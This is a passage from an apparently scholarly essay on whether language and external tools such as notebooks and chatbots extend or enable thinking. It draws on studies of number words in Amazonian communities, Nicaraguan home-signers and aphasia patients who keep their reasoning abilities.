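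The two accounts describe tampering differently. Suppose Otto's nephew changes the entry to 51st Street during the night. If the notebook holds Otto's beliefs, one of them may have changed while he slept. If he merely uses the notebook, he still trusts it, and the nephew has misled him. Most people would probably choose the second description, but if a surgeon had altered Inga's memory, they would say that she now believed something false. Clark and Chalmers list tampering among the puzzles they do not answer categorically. Requiring that Otto accepted the entry himself would solve this puzzle, but that is the condition they consider doubtful.

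Later defenders have partly given up the claim that inner and outer resources do the same job. *From computers to cultivation* contrasts the older "parity principle", which requires equal function, with a "complementarity principle", by which an outside resource can count as part of a mind because it does something the brain does badly. In long multiplication, for example, paper keeps the partial results in view for as long as the person needs them. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Robert Wilson and Clark, who describe inner and outer contributions as "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary".

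This answers Rupert's point about memory, since nobody now expects a notebook to behave like a brain. But Otto's case is persuasive because the notebook does what Inga's memory does. If equal function no longer matters, something else has to explain why the aid is part of the thinker. Complementing the brain isn't enough, since a bicycle complements a rider's legs without becoming part of them. The usual suggestion is close two-way interaction, as when a writer drafts a sentence, reads it back and changes her mind about what she wanted to say. Such interaction happens, but it comes in degrees, and there is no obvious point at which a tool becomes part of the thinker. Clark and Chalmers say that their concern is how people *ought* to use the word "belief", so the thesis is partly a proposal about which way of grouping things is most useful.

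### What words do for a thinker

Language is the external tool that matters most to the social view of intelligence. Clark's *Magic words* (1998) compares language to tools such as sextants, maps and slide rules. A slide rule turns a hard multiplication into the easy task of reading a scale by eye. Clark argues that language likewise changes the problem the brain has to solve, as well as being a way to communicate.

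van Cranenburgh (2008), in *Language & Thought*, lists the six kinds of help that Clark describes. The first is memory, since writing keeps what a person would forget. Words also simplify surroundings, as when a sign marked "Exit" spares a visitor from working out the plan of a building. A stated plan, such as lunch on Tuesday at one, lets two people coordinate without thinking the matter through again each day. Then there is path-dependent learning, in which what people can learn next depends on what they have learned already. An idea that one person can't take any further may, once in words, reach somebody better prepared for it. Talking to oneself directs attention, as when a learner driver mutters the steps of a manoeuvre. Finally, a writer can cut, reorder and compare sentences on a page in a way that would be hard with bare thoughts.

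Clark also compares words with mangroves. Trees usually grow on existing land, but a mangrove can take root in shallow water, where its roots trap mud until an island forms. Similarly, a sentence can come first and further thoughts collect around it. Someone who has put an opinion into words can ask whether it is true, what follows from it and who would disagree. Clark thinks much of our thinking about thinking depends on putting thoughts into words.

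Clark's *Language, embodiment, and the cognitive niche* uses as evidence an experiment in which researchers taught chimpanzees to match one plastic token with pairs of identical objects, such as two cups, and a different token with pairs of unlike objects, such as a cup and a shoe. The trained chimpanzees could then judge whether two pairs were alike in being matched or mismatched, which untrained ones generally cannot do. Clark proposes that each pair now calls its token to mind, so the chimpanzees can compare two tokens instead of two relations. The experiment supports the origin claim, because the ability came from a system of symbols that people supplied. It doesn't support the location claim, because by Clark's account the chimpanzees were using tokens they remembered.

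Human speech raises the same difficulty, because people do much of their thinking in silent words, with nothing outside the head to point to. Wheeler (2004) approves of much in Clark's treatment of this inner rehearsal but thinks that significant difficulties remain. Clark (2006) proposes in *Material Symbols* that words keep their own form when people think with them, and that the brain doesn't have to translate them into an inner code. On this view, public language is like a spade, which adds to a digger's power without becoming muscle. The comparison suits written notes but is harder to apply to a word that someone only imagines, which is more like the digger's memory of a spade.

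### Techniques inside the head

Dascal, a philosopher at Tel Aviv University, avoids this difficulty in *Language as a Cognitive Technology* (2002) by allowing that a technology can be mental. He defines a cognitive technology as any systematic means that people have created and routinely use for purposes such as knowing, remembering or deciding. The wheel is not one, even when it helps somebody travel to a scientific conference. An abacus is one, and so is a trick for memorising names, although the trick has no physical parts.

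According to Dascal, language affects thinking as an environment, a resource and a tool. As an environment, it influences people whether or not they notice, sometimes for the worse. In one classic puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 4 on the other". Many choose the A and the 4, the cards the rule mentions. The correct choice is the A and the 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 4 would break the rule.

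Language is a resource when people deliberately use something it already offers, such as a subject's name to look it up in an index. It becomes a tool when they reshape it for a particular purpose. Dascal's best example comes from the historian Reviel Netz, who found that 71 stock phrases make up most of the text of Book II of Euclid's *Elements*. Greek mathematicians lacked most of the symbols of modern algebra, and Netz suggests that the fixed phrases did a similar job. Because the surrounding wording stayed the same, a reader could see when one object replaced another.

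Dascal also separates aids that are strictly necessary for some kind of thinking from those that merely make it easier. He notes that most of his linguistic examples are internal, and that people have suggested only a few of them as necessary. His account fits the origin claim very well, because generations of mathematicians developed the phrases and each student learned them. But a technique that a student has mastered is now in the student's head, so calling language a technology doesn't show that thinking happens outside the head.

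### Whose thought is it?

Dror and Harnad (2008), in *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology*, agree that language is a cognitive technology but reject the extended mind outright. They define thinking as a mental state, and a mental state as one that somebody feels. Their test for whether something can have mental states is whether it could have a migraine. When an issue is a headache for the US Congress, each member may have a headache, but there is no additional one that Congress feels. They think the same holds for thoughts, so people can pass mental work to other brains, books and computers, but only the people think.

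Dror and Harnad also argue that the boundary of an extended mind would be arbitrary. One can describe a toaster and the bread in it as a single system, but it is simpler to say that the toaster acts on the bread. A telescope lets an astronomer see further by improving what reaches the eye, and they see no reason to treat a book differently. They accept that a brain could in principle work with some of its parts miles away and connected by radio, but they would call this a spread-out body rather than a mind that includes its tools. They also ask who would be doing the thinking if a thought were spread over several brains, a library and a computer network.

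That last question is a good one for anyone who attributes intelligence to a whole community. But as an argument against Otto's having the belief, it also counts against Inga's. Dror and Harnad accept that when someone asks herself what seven times nine is and "sixty-three" comes to mind, she is aware of the answer but not of the process that found it. They doubt that such an unconscious process is mental, even though it happens in her brain. By that standard, Inga's unrecalled knowledge of the museum's address isn't mental either. Clark and Chalmers had anticipated this view, calling it extreme but perhaps the most consistent way to deny that Otto has the belief. Dror and Harnad leave open whether the unconscious processes behind thought might include a search engine.

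In the interview *What is Extended Mind?* (organism.earth), Chalmers accepts that a phone number enters his consciousness only when he looks it up. He argues that a memory also stays outside consciousness until it is recalled, and that a phone or the Internet can in principle be part of the mind without being part of consciousness. The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts about Otto. They disagree about whether a mind includes what a person has stored or only what the person feels. Dror and Harnad's definition has the drawback of excluding most of what anyone knows at a given moment.

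### A language that nobody owns

Otto wrote his notebook, and he alone relies on it. Huge numbers of people use English, but no single speaker created it or accepted its words one by one, and it changes without their consent. If English were part of each speaker's mind, as the notebook may be part of Otto's, all those minds would overlap, and a shift in usage in one place would alter distant speakers who had never heard of the change.

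Clark and Chalmers distinguish their thesis, that something like Otto's notebook can be part of a mind, from Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge's older thesis that what a person's words mean depends partly on things outside the person. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something true about elms, because other speakers know which trees they are. But this dependence needn't affect what the person does next, whereas changing the address in Otto's notebook would send him to a different street.

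The conditions on the notebook also give an awkward result for language. The words a speaker knows meet them easily, since they are always available, come to mind quickly and need no checking. But she knows these words through her own brain, so they extend her mind no more than Inga's memory extends Inga's. The words in libraries and in other people's speech are outside her, but they mostly fail the conditions, because she acts without consulting most of them and doesn't believe everything she reads or hears. Her own diary might meet the conditions, but it would do so as a record she keeps, much like Otto's notebook.

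Language outside the head comes closest to counting as part of a mind when people talk to each other. Clark and Chalmers suggest that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's memory might hold the other's beliefs, and that a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about their favourite dishes. Language provides most of the connection between the two people in such cases, but the belief itself is in the waiter's head.

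Defenders of the location claim also disagree about what qualifies. Barack and Jaegle exclude anything present across different types of task, which would seem to rule out Otto's notebook, since he uses it for everything. Clark and Chalmers include the notebook for that same reason. The argument from equal function makes a respectable case for the location claim about a few private records. For a public language, it justifies at most the support claim, that people need words on a page or from one another while they work. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's later view that thinking is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". On that view, the extended mind is still Otto's, and the thesis doesn't imply that a community or a language has a mind.

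### Language models as extensions of a mind

Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), a short article in *Nature Communications*. He argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and whatever else was useful, and that using chatbots continues the habit. He cites a study of Go players, whose moves became more original after programs began to beat the best of them, and not simply because they copied the programs. The players made those moves without a program's help during the game, so the example is evidence that people can learn from machines, but not that the machine is part of the player.

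Clark also wants people to become better at judging when to trust such systems. This sensible advice conflicts with the 1998 conditions, under which Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he trusts it automatically. By that standard, a chatbot may count as part of a credulous user's mind but not a careful user's. Otto's notebook also gives him back what he wrote, whereas a chatbot composes sentences that its user has never seen, let alone accepted. This makes it a poor substitute for memory and more like a collaborator. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for this sort of joint production, which they place between work that a person directs from within and processes extended into outside things.

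In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers asks whether a chatbot's user is addressing the model's weights, the hardware or something tied to the particular conversation, and he favours the last. He is willing to attribute "quasi-beliefs" to it, meaning states that make sense of its behaviour as beliefs would, whether or not it is conscious. If he is right, a chatbot is more like the waiter than the notebook, because it has something like views of its own.

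A machine can also draw on resources outside itself. Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about philosophy, retrieves passages from a store of texts outside the model, much as Otto looks up an address. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* proposes that a machine could be at the centre of an extended system with people among its resources. A model that asks a person for a fact it lacks would then be using that person's memory as Otto uses his notebook.

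## Number words: an ability that arrives with a piece of vocabulary

Number words allow a more direct test of what language adds to thinking than the case of Otto, where people agree on his behaviour and mostly dispute how to describe it. The test is possible because some communities have very few number words. Mundurukú, spoken in the Brazilian state of Pará, has words only for one to five, and Pirahã, another Brazilian language, seems to have no exact number words. If reasoning about exact quantities depends on number words, speakers of these languages should struggle with it, however capable they are in other ways.

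### Estimating and counting

People, including infants, can judge quantities without counting, and so can many animals. They recognise up to about three objects exactly. With larger sets they estimate, and their guesses spread more widely as the set grows. Psychologists measure this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the guesses (their typical spread) divided by the size of the set. When adults estimate, it stays at about 0.15 whether the set has five objects or ten.

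Suppose a woman guesses the number of objects in front of her without counting. Her guesses follow a bell curve centred on the right answer, with a standard deviation of 0.15 times the number of objects, and she rounds each guess to the nearest whole number. For four objects the standard deviation is 0.6, and she will be exactly right about 60 per cent of the time. For seven it is 1.05, and she will be right about 37 per cent of the time. For ten it is 1.5, and she will be right about 26 per cent of the time. Her average guess is still correct, so she can easily tell ten objects from twenty, but not nine from ten. If she counts instead, she is almost as reliable with ten objects as with four.

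### Spools and balloons

The Pirahã are hunter-gatherers who live along the Maici River and numbered fewer than 200 in the early 2000s. Gordon (2004), in *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, tested seven of them, mostly by laying out a row of objects and asking them to put down the same number of batteries. When the two rows lay side by side, the participants were right about three-quarters of the time, even with the largest sets. In harder versions, their accuracy with large sets fell to zero, but their average answers were almost exactly right, and their coefficient of variation was about 0.15, much like that of college students when they estimate. They evidently understood the tasks and were trying, but were estimating. Gordon called the result a "rare and perhaps unique case for strong linguistic determinism", the view that a language can prevent its speakers from having certain concepts.

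Gordon had reported Pirahã words for roughly one (*hói*), two and many. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) first checked this vocabulary. They showed Pirahã speakers one spool of thread and added more, up to ten, asking each time how many there were. Everyone used *hói* for a single spool. When the researchers started with ten spools and took them away, speakers used *hói* for as many as six. The word therefore probably means something like "few", and Pirahã appears to have no word even for "one".

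They then gave 14 people, most of the adults in one village, a set of matching tasks. The participants always answered by laying balloons in a line, so the tasks differed only in how the researchers presented the spools.

In a trial where seven spools stay in a row on the table, a participant can match them by putting one balloon next to each spool. She doesn't need to know that there are seven, only that each spool gets exactly one balloon. The Pirahã got 54 of 56 such trials right.

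Now suppose the researcher hides the seven spools behind a folder before the participant starts. The participant no longer has a row to match, so she needs another way to know when to stop. An English speaker would count the spools before they were hidden, then count out balloons until reaching "seven". A participant without number words has only a rough impression of seven and will often put down six or eight. The Pirahã got 24 of 56 of these trials right, and 12 of 36 when the researcher dropped the spools one at a time into an opaque cup.

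Memory does not fully explain the errors. In another version the spools stayed in view, but the row ran away from the participant, at right angles to the line of balloons, and the Pirahã again got only 24 of 56 right. They could have paired the objects by pointing at each spool in turn, but had no practice in doing so. They struggled to carry an exact quantity from one place to another, as well as from one moment to the next.

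Frank and colleagues concluded that number words are a cognitive technology for keeping track of the exact size of a large set across time, space and the senses, as when someone hears seven knocks and puts down seven coins. The words do not create the idea of exact quantity. On this account, the Pirahã already understood that one balloon too many spoils a match, but they lacked a way to store the exact size of a large set.

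This part of the argument is less secure than the part based on failures with hidden objects. Frank and colleagues suspected that Gordon's participants had done worse at side-by-side matching because batteries roll about on an uneven surface. According to Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon*, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene expressed disbelief in response, and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke raised the possibility of experimental bias. When another team later repeated the side-by-side task, the Pirahã could not consistently match more than three objects even with nothing to remember. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* compares the three studies and describes language as adding to people's ability to recognise exact quantities above three. The studies all found that the Pirahã can't reliably remember a large exact number, but their results differ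 on how well the Pirahã can match quantities without relying on memory.

English speakers lose the same ability when they can't use their number words. In *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008) found that English speakers who are prevented from counting match quantities much as the Pirahã do. In *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012) likewise found that a distracting verbal task disrupts exact number in people who have known the words since childhood. These results are good evidence for the support claim.

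### Number words without a counting routine

Having a few number words does not guarantee that people use them exactly. In *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004) tested 55 speakers of Mundurukú and 10 French speakers. Mundurukú speakers have a word for five, which can be translated as "a handful", but they used it for anything from five to nine dots. When shown five dots, they used it only 28 per cent of the time. They rarely counted, although some could do so slowly by matching fingers and toes to the dots.

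Pica and colleagues then compared approximate and exact arithmetic in the same people. Participants saw two clouds of 20 to 80 dots and pointed to the larger one. Even the youngest Mundurukú children were right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Participants also watched two sets of dots go into a can and judged whether the total was larger or smaller than a third set. The Mundurukú did this as precisely as the French, although the numbers were far beyond any they could name.

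The exact task used much smaller numbers. Participants watched some dots go into the can and some come out, then pointed to a picture of none, one or two dots to show how many remained. The answer was always small enough for the Mundurukú to name. They were close to perfect when fewer than four dots went in, but with eight they were right about half the time, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The French participants made almost no mistakes.

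The Mundurukú can subtract, since they followed the procedure correctly with small sets and did better than chance with large ones, but they lack an exact value for the starting number. Pica and colleagues suggest that a counting routine matters more than the number names themselves, because counting pairs each object with one word and makes the last word stand for the whole set. On that reading, an ordered list of number words and the habit of reciting it are useful, while a word for five helps little on its own.

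### Money, fingers and schooling

None of this proves that the missing words cause the difficulty, because the Pirahã differ from English speakers in much more than vocabulary. They don't use currency or units of measurement or keep track of their ages, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the "Cognitive Technology" of Number Words* points out. Perhaps they seldom care whether there are seven fish or eight. The gap could also come from schooling, or from the oddness of a stranger asking them to copy a row of spools.

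In *Number without a language model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011) tested four deaf adults in Nicaragua who could help to separate these explanations. The four could not hear Spanish and had never had the chance to learn a sign language, so they communicated with family and friends through gestures of their own. Researchers call such people home-signers. All four held jobs, earned money and recognised notes and coins. Three did better than chance on every money task, including deciding whether nine 10-unit coins were worth more than a 100-unit note. All four lived among people who count and had practical reasons to care about exact amounts.

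In matching tasks like those given to the Pirahã, the home-signers were right 93 per cent of the time with sets of up to three and 33 per cent with larger ones. Four unschooled hearing Nicaraguans who spoke Spanish scored 91 per cent on the larger sets, so lack of schooling can't account for the difference. Two deaf users of American Sign Language scored 94 per cent, so deafness can't account for it either. The experimenter, who knew no sign language, explained the tasks to these two with the same improvised gestures she used with the home-signers, so the home-signers are unlikely to have simply misunderstood the tasks.

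The home-signers also seemed to know that every set has an exact size. An experimenter put some objects in a box, held up the right number of fingers, and then stirred the objects, removed one or doubled them. When the number had not changed, the home-signers repeated the original gesture 97 per cent of the time. When it had changed, they never did, and they nearly always adjusted the number of fingers in the right direction. But they had no reliable way to find the new number. In retelling a story about ten sheep, one of them held up nine fingers. They sometimes matched fingers to objects they could see, but none of them used fingers to keep track of a series of knocks, where it would have helped most.

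This largely rules out the idea that people acquire exact number simply by living in a society that uses it. The study was small, however, and home-signers lack a whole conventional language, not only its number words, so some other part of language might be responsible for exact number. Spaepen and colleagues mention grammatical rules for combining expressions as one possibility. They also allow that tallies, written numerals or an abacus might work in place of spoken words.

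### As far as a person can count

The Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, allow a cleaner comparison because their language has the number words, but some people learn more of them than others. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, tested 30 adults. Half could count to between 6 and 20, and the other half to at least 40. Participants saw a row of pebbles and had to lay out the same number, either alongside it or in a line at right angles to it. The researchers added a pebble to the row after a correct answer and removed one after a mistake, to find roughly where each person switched from exact matching to estimating.

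When the lines were at right angles, people started making mistakes at or below the highest number they could count to. MIT News' *Study suggests words are needed to think about numbers* gives the example that someone who can count to 15 would start making mistakes at around 13 or 14. People may be less sure of the last few number words they know.

The researchers did not control how many number words the Tsimane' learned, so those who count higher may also be more interested in numbers or have had more schooling. These differences could explain why some people did better than others, but they less easily explain why each person's limit so closely followed how high that person could count. Pitt and colleagues call their evidence unambiguous, which is too strong for a study that measured the knowledge of 30 people without changing it.

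One of their results also casts some doubt on the view that exact matching needs no words when the objects are side by side. The Association for Psychological Science reports that people who could count no higher than 20 got 70 per cent of these easier trials right when there were more than five pebbles. That is closer to Gordon's results among the Pirahã than to the near-perfect scores Frank and colleagues recorded. Perhaps practice in counting also teaches people to notice that a match has to be exact.

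Schooling matters mainly as a way to learn the counting routine. O'Shaughnessy, Cruz Cordero and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse mathematical knowledge among indigenous Amazonians*, combined data on more than 800 Tsimane' children and found full counters only among those who had attended school. But *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language with exactly twenty number words* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same research found that more than half of the Tsimane' adults without schooling could count. They may have learned through trade instead.

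Da Silva Sinha and colleagues studied the Awetý, a community of about 365 people in central Brazil. All the speakers they tested counted to twenty without hesitation and said that it was impossible to go further in Awetý, although earlier descriptions had said that their counting stopped at five or ten. The number expressions are based on the body, with ten meaning roughly "our hands are complete" and twenty "our feet are complete". Twelve speakers with limited teaching in mathematics matched rows of up to twenty blocks with about 97 per cent accuracy. When they had to lay out one block for each knock they heard, with the numbers in random order, they scored 87.5 per cent. None of the differences between their scores and those of 12 speakers of Brazilian Portuguese was statistically reliable.

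The Awetý fit the pattern, but they are not as strong a test of it as they could be, because the researchers gave them nothing beyond twenty and many of them also knew Portuguese numbers. The corrected description is also useful because arguments about what people can do without words depend on outsiders having recorded the vocabulary correctly.

The strongest evidence that words are not necessary comes from Australia. Brian Butterworth and colleagues gave exact number tasks to English-speaking children in Melbourne and to children who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, languages without words for high exact numbers, and the groups did equally well. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition in an indigenous Amazonian group* (2022) explains that the Indigenous children used spatial strategies, while those in Melbourne relied on language. So people can sometimes keep track of an exact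 quantity without number words. Edward Gibson, who worked on both the Pirahã and the Tsimane' studies, told MIT News that fingers could replace words, as long as a person has some independent way of representing the number. Emma Young, a writer for the British Psychological Society, gives the example of an abacus, whose patterns of counters can stand for very large numbers. Like number words, though, an abacus is an invention that people have to learn from others.

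### One ability gained, others left alone

Using exact numbers is probably the best example of an ability that people can gain separately from other abilities. The Mundurukú compared and added large quantities well without it. The home-signers did as well as their hearing siblings and friends on tests of mental rotation, in which people imagine turning a shape. Gordon described the Pirahã's hunting, spatial and linguistic skills as remarkable. A general lack of intelligence would not produce this pattern.

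The way children learn to count also fits this picture. Tsimane' children learn the meaning of "one", then "two", "three" and "four", in that order. They then grasp all the other number words they know at about the same time, according to MIT News. Children in industrialised societies go through the same steps several years earlier. The sudden change suggests they have understood that each word in the list means exactly one more than the word before it. A child who understands this can use "nine" correctly without a separate lesson on sets of nine.

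People can gain one of these abilities without another, but the separation is not complete. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues cite research linking schooling to the approximate number sense among the Mundurukú, so education may also affect the rougher ability. Even exact recognition of one, two or three objects may owe something to language. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (2025) reports weaker performance with these small sets among deaf and hard-of-hearing children who were exposed to their first language late.

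### Spatial words

Words for position may have a similar effect. A woman who has lost her bearings in a plain room might remember that her keys are to the left of the blue wall. This phrase combines a colour with a direction, and she can keep it in mind as she turns around. Frank and colleagues cite experiments in which adults doing a distracting verbal task could not use this sort of strategy and navigated as infants and other animals do. They report the same pattern for colour. Having a word for a shade helps people find and remember it, but not while they are doing a verbal task.

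In both cases language seems to add a quick and convenient way to store information without changing perception much. Frank and colleagues note that people whose languages have particular expressions can use the spatial strategies, but that other research suggests people can manage without them. The effect is weaker than for number, where people who lack the words, or some substitute, often can't do the task at all.

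Evidence from deaf people is mixed. Lupyan and colleagues cite a study in which deaf children without a conventional sign language struggled with spatial reasoning. The Nicaraguan home-signers, however, rotated shapes in their minds as well as hearing people did. The tasks may differ in how much they depend on describing a relation, such as one object being above another. Such a relation may be easier to notice and remember with a name for it, whereas someone can imagine a shape turning without words.

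Unlike most vocabulary, number words also have a fixed order. "Seven" helps because it has a set place in a list, and anyone who can recite the list can use it to find out how many objects there are. "Left" and "above" pick out useful relations but don't come with such a procedure, so learning a new word for a position or a colour may make some tasks easier without bringing a new ability as distinct as counting.

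## People who lose language and go on reasoning

English speakers who are busy with a verbal task lose track of exact quantities, much as people without number words do. This could mean that people need language while they are reasoning. Aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, allows a stronger test because it can be permanent. People with severe aphasia can neither build a sentence nor understand one. If thinking depends on language from moment to moment, their thinking should break down too.

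### Three men who could still calculate

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men in their late fifties, whom they call S.A., S.O. and P.R. Each had lived for at least three years with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. To test their grammar, the researchers gave them a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" and two pictures, one of which showed the lion killing the man. The men also did arithmetic in ordinary digits, with pencil and paper.

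| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a spoken sentence to one of two pictures (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Naming pictures aloud (out of 60) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (out of 80) | 76 | 59 | 72 |
| Multiplying by 13, 15 or 18 (out of 36) | 36 | 32 | 33 |
| Subtractions and divisions in which the order matters (out of 80) | 77 | 69 | 75 |
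| Problems with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

Some of these problems need something very like grammar. "60 ÷ 12" and "12 ÷ 60" contain the same symbols in a different order, just as the two sentences about the man and the lion contain the same words. In 36 ÷ (3 × 2), the brackets make the answer 6, but ignoring them and working from left to right gives 24. Only seven of the men's 52 mistakes on the bracket problems came from working straight through from left to right. Few people learn the 13, 15 and 18 times tables by heart, so the men were probably calculating those answers rather than reciting them.

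The patients don't seem to have been using number words silently either. When S.A. heard a number between 20 and 100, he matched it to the right digits only 46 per cent of the time, but he made only four mistakes in 80 ordinary sums. Varley and colleagues conclude that an adult can do mathematics without the grammar and vocabulary of language, though they say children may need number words to learn it.

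This is consistent with the findings from the Amazon and Nicaragua. The three men grew up with number words, and after losing most of their language they still had a complete written notation for numbers. Arabic numerals are as much a cultural invention as English is. The men's arithmetic counts against the idea that exact calculation needs a spoken language, but not against the idea that it needs some shared system of symbols.

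S.O., a former university professor with advanced mathematical skills, did worst of the three on ordinary sums, so his background is little reason to think the group untypical. A more important limitation is that all three men still understood many single words, and could match 60 or 61 of 66 spoken words to the right picture out of four. The study is therefore better evidence that reasoning doesn't need sentences than that it doesn't need words. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) describes more severe cases, people with global aphasia who keep only a small set of words. Some of them can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect.

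### Other people's beliefs, and logic

Some people with impaired language can still reason about what other people believe, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. In a typical test, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, someone moves them to a shelf, and the person taking the test has to say or show where Anna will look. In a harder version, they have to work out what Ben thinks Anna thinks. Some psychologists have proposed that children learn to do this by mastering sentences such as "Anna thinks that the keys are in the drawer". *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) cites a person with severely impaired grammar who did as well as healthy people on both versions. It also cites an earlier case, reported by Varley and Michael Siegal, of a person with aphasia who could reason about both causes and beliefs.

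Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, extended the work to logic. They gave two people with severe aphasia 30 puzzles in which they had to find the shape that completes a pattern. G.S., who was 50 and had had a stroke two years earlier, solved 26. S.A., who was 78, solved 25. His initials, his age and the infection that damaged his brain at 45 all match the S.A. of the 2005 study, so he is almost certainly the same man. By then he had lived for 33 years with very little grammar. Both patients also worked out hidden rules from lists of numbers, such as the rule that turns 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7.

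### A network that stays quiet

Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. The language network is a set of connected areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond when a person understands or produces language, whether spoken, written or signed. Its exact position varies between people, so researchers locate it in each person by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to lists of made-up words. They then measure activity in those areas during other tasks.

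According to Fedorenko and colleagues, the language network is largely inactive while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what somebody else believes. Other areas do this work. A "multiple demand" network becomes active during many kinds of difficult problem, and a separate network is used to think about other people's thoughts. In one study, however, the language network responded to pictures of events, though less than to sentences describing them. People with aphasia still judged such pictures as well as healthy people did, so the network can take part in a task without being necessary for it.

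Kean and colleagues scanned healthy adults (29, according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*) while they solved logic problems. In one easy problem, the premises "if the block is large, it is not yellow" and "the block is large" lead to the conclusion "it is not yellow." A harder problem keeps the first premise but changes the second to "the block is yellow," which leads to "it is not large." The two problems take about the same linguistic effort to read, but the second takes more thought. The extra difficulty produced little or no response in the language network.

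The comparison subtracts brain activity on easy problems from activity on hard ones, so it would miss any logical work the language network does for both. Drijvers, Small and Skipper raised a broader form of this complaint in a 2025 letter to *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*. They suspect that studies using natural conversation, with fewer subtractions and less averaging, would show language spread widely across the brain. If they are right, the less active areas are only part of what the brain uses for language, and their low activity is weaker evidence than it seems. Fedorenko and two colleagues published a reply. The evidence from aphasia doesn't depend on which brain areas scientists assign to language, because it rests on whether patients can understand sentences.

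Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, but not which ones are needed for it. To find that out, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, studied 80 people with lasting damage to one part of the brain. They used scans of healthy people, 220 for the language network and 63 for the multiple-demand network, to map where each network usually lies, and then weighted each patient's damage by these maps. For example, a cubic centimetre of damage in a place that responds to language in 60 per cent of people would count as 0.6 cubic centimetres of damage to the language network.

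The researchers estimated each patient's loss by comparing their scores on two sets of puzzles with the scores expected from their age and their general ability before the injury. Greater damage to the multiple demand network went with a larger loss (a correlation of −0.30), but damage to the language network did not (0.04). On a test of how many words a person can produce in a minute, patients with more damage to the language network produced fewer words (−0.28), while damage to the multiple demand network had no reliable effect.

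The reversal shows that the measure of language damage was measuring something real. Still, a correlation of −0.30 explains only about 9 per cent of the variation between patients. The researchers also excluded anyone with obvious aphasia, so their result covers only mild damage to the language network. Evidence about severe damage has to come from the handful of severe cases.

### Is language mainly for communication?

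Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language reflects the sophistication of human thought rather than producing it. They think people use it mainly to communicate. Part of their argument is that the form of languages seems to suit speakers and listeners. For example, common words tend to be short, and word order tends to keep related words close together.

They illustrate the point about word order with the sentence "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas". If neighbouring words are counted as 1 apart, the distances between directly related words add up to 13 in English, 15 in the order typical of Japanese, and 20 and 22 in two orders that are rare among the world's languages. Sentences with longer distances are harder to produce and understand. Words with several meanings would also be a nuisance in a private code for thinking, but they are efficient in conversation,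 where the listener can usually tell which meaning applies.

This probably does not settle what language does inside the head. In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2024) argues that a compact code can help people think as well as speak. To predict that someone will get wet, we only need to know that it is raining and that she is outside without an umbrella or hat. A full picture of the street would add much irrelevant detail. If Rothschild is right, we would expect language to be compact whether it is for thinking or for communicating. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that other theories could explain some of these features.

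Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition reject the conclusion entirely. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, a rejoinder from October 2024, Watumull argues from aesthetics and linguistic theory that language isn't for anything, and that it creates thoughts instead of expressing them. Anyone who holds this view has to explain where S.A.'s thoughts came from. Fred Adams, whose objections to the extended mind came up in the discussion of Otto, takes such patients as evidence for Jerry Fodor's theory that people think in an inner code distinct from any spoken language (*Global aphasia and the language of thought*, 2020). That claims more than the cases support, because they are good evidence that people can reason without English but don't show what they use instead.

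Even Fedorenko and colleagues think our species could probably not have done so well without the knowledge that language let people pass on and build up over generations. But they doubt that language also gave people new ways to think.

### Patients whose reasoning suffers

Some people with aphasia do worse than S.A. did. Lupyan and colleagues, the main defenders of a larger role for language, cite a 2015 study by Baldo and colleagues in which people with aphasia did badly at reasoning that seemed to involve no words. They also cite research showing that people with aphasia have difficulty attending to a single feature, such as the colour shared by a cherry and a brick. A word like "red" ought to help with this.

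Fedorenko and colleagues answer that the language network lies close to the areas used for other difficult thinking, so an injury will often damage both. A study by Macoir and colleagues, reviewed in *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders*, fits this explanation. It compared 14 people who had a form of dementia that affects language with 28 healthy people. Calculation was the patients' most impaired number skill, and their overall number scores were still lower than the healthy group's after the researchers allowed for their language problems. Loss of language therefore did not fully explain their trouble with numbers.

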